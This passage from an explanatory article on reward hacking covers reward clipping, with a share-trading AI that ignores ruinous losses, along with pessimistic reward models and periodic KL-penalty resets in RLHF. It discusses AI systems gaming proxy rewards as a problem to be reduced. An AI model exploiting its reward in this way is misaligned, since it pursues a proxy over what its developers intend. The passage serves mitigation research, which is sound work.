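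Bounding rewards has a drawback when the extreme values are real. Kwa and his co-authors give the example of a share-trading AI whose results depend heavily on a few huge gains and losses. If its rewards were clipped, the AI would have no reason to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

Developers can also correct the reward itself. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to give low scores to unfamiliar answers. In the paper's experiments, a KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one. This is encouraging for RLHF, but the method relies on the reward model being pessimistic about every unfamiliar answer the language model can find, which is harder to guarantee for a planner with far more options.

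### Resetting the starting point

Some developers periodically replace the starting model with the current one, so the divergence restarts at zero, a form of the renewed allowance discussed earlier. In theory, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward. After k rounds the factor is proportional to e^(kr/β), the same as after one round with a penalty k times weaker. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 should therefore lead to the same policy as one round at β = 0.01.

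*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested this prediction. After 1,200 training steps, the measured reward with resets was roughly in the range that training without them produced, but the true reward was significantly higher. The theory of the best policy doesn't explain this difference, which the researchers attribute to the path that training takes. A planner that went straight to the best plan would follow no such path, so ten resets would only make its penalty ten times weaker.
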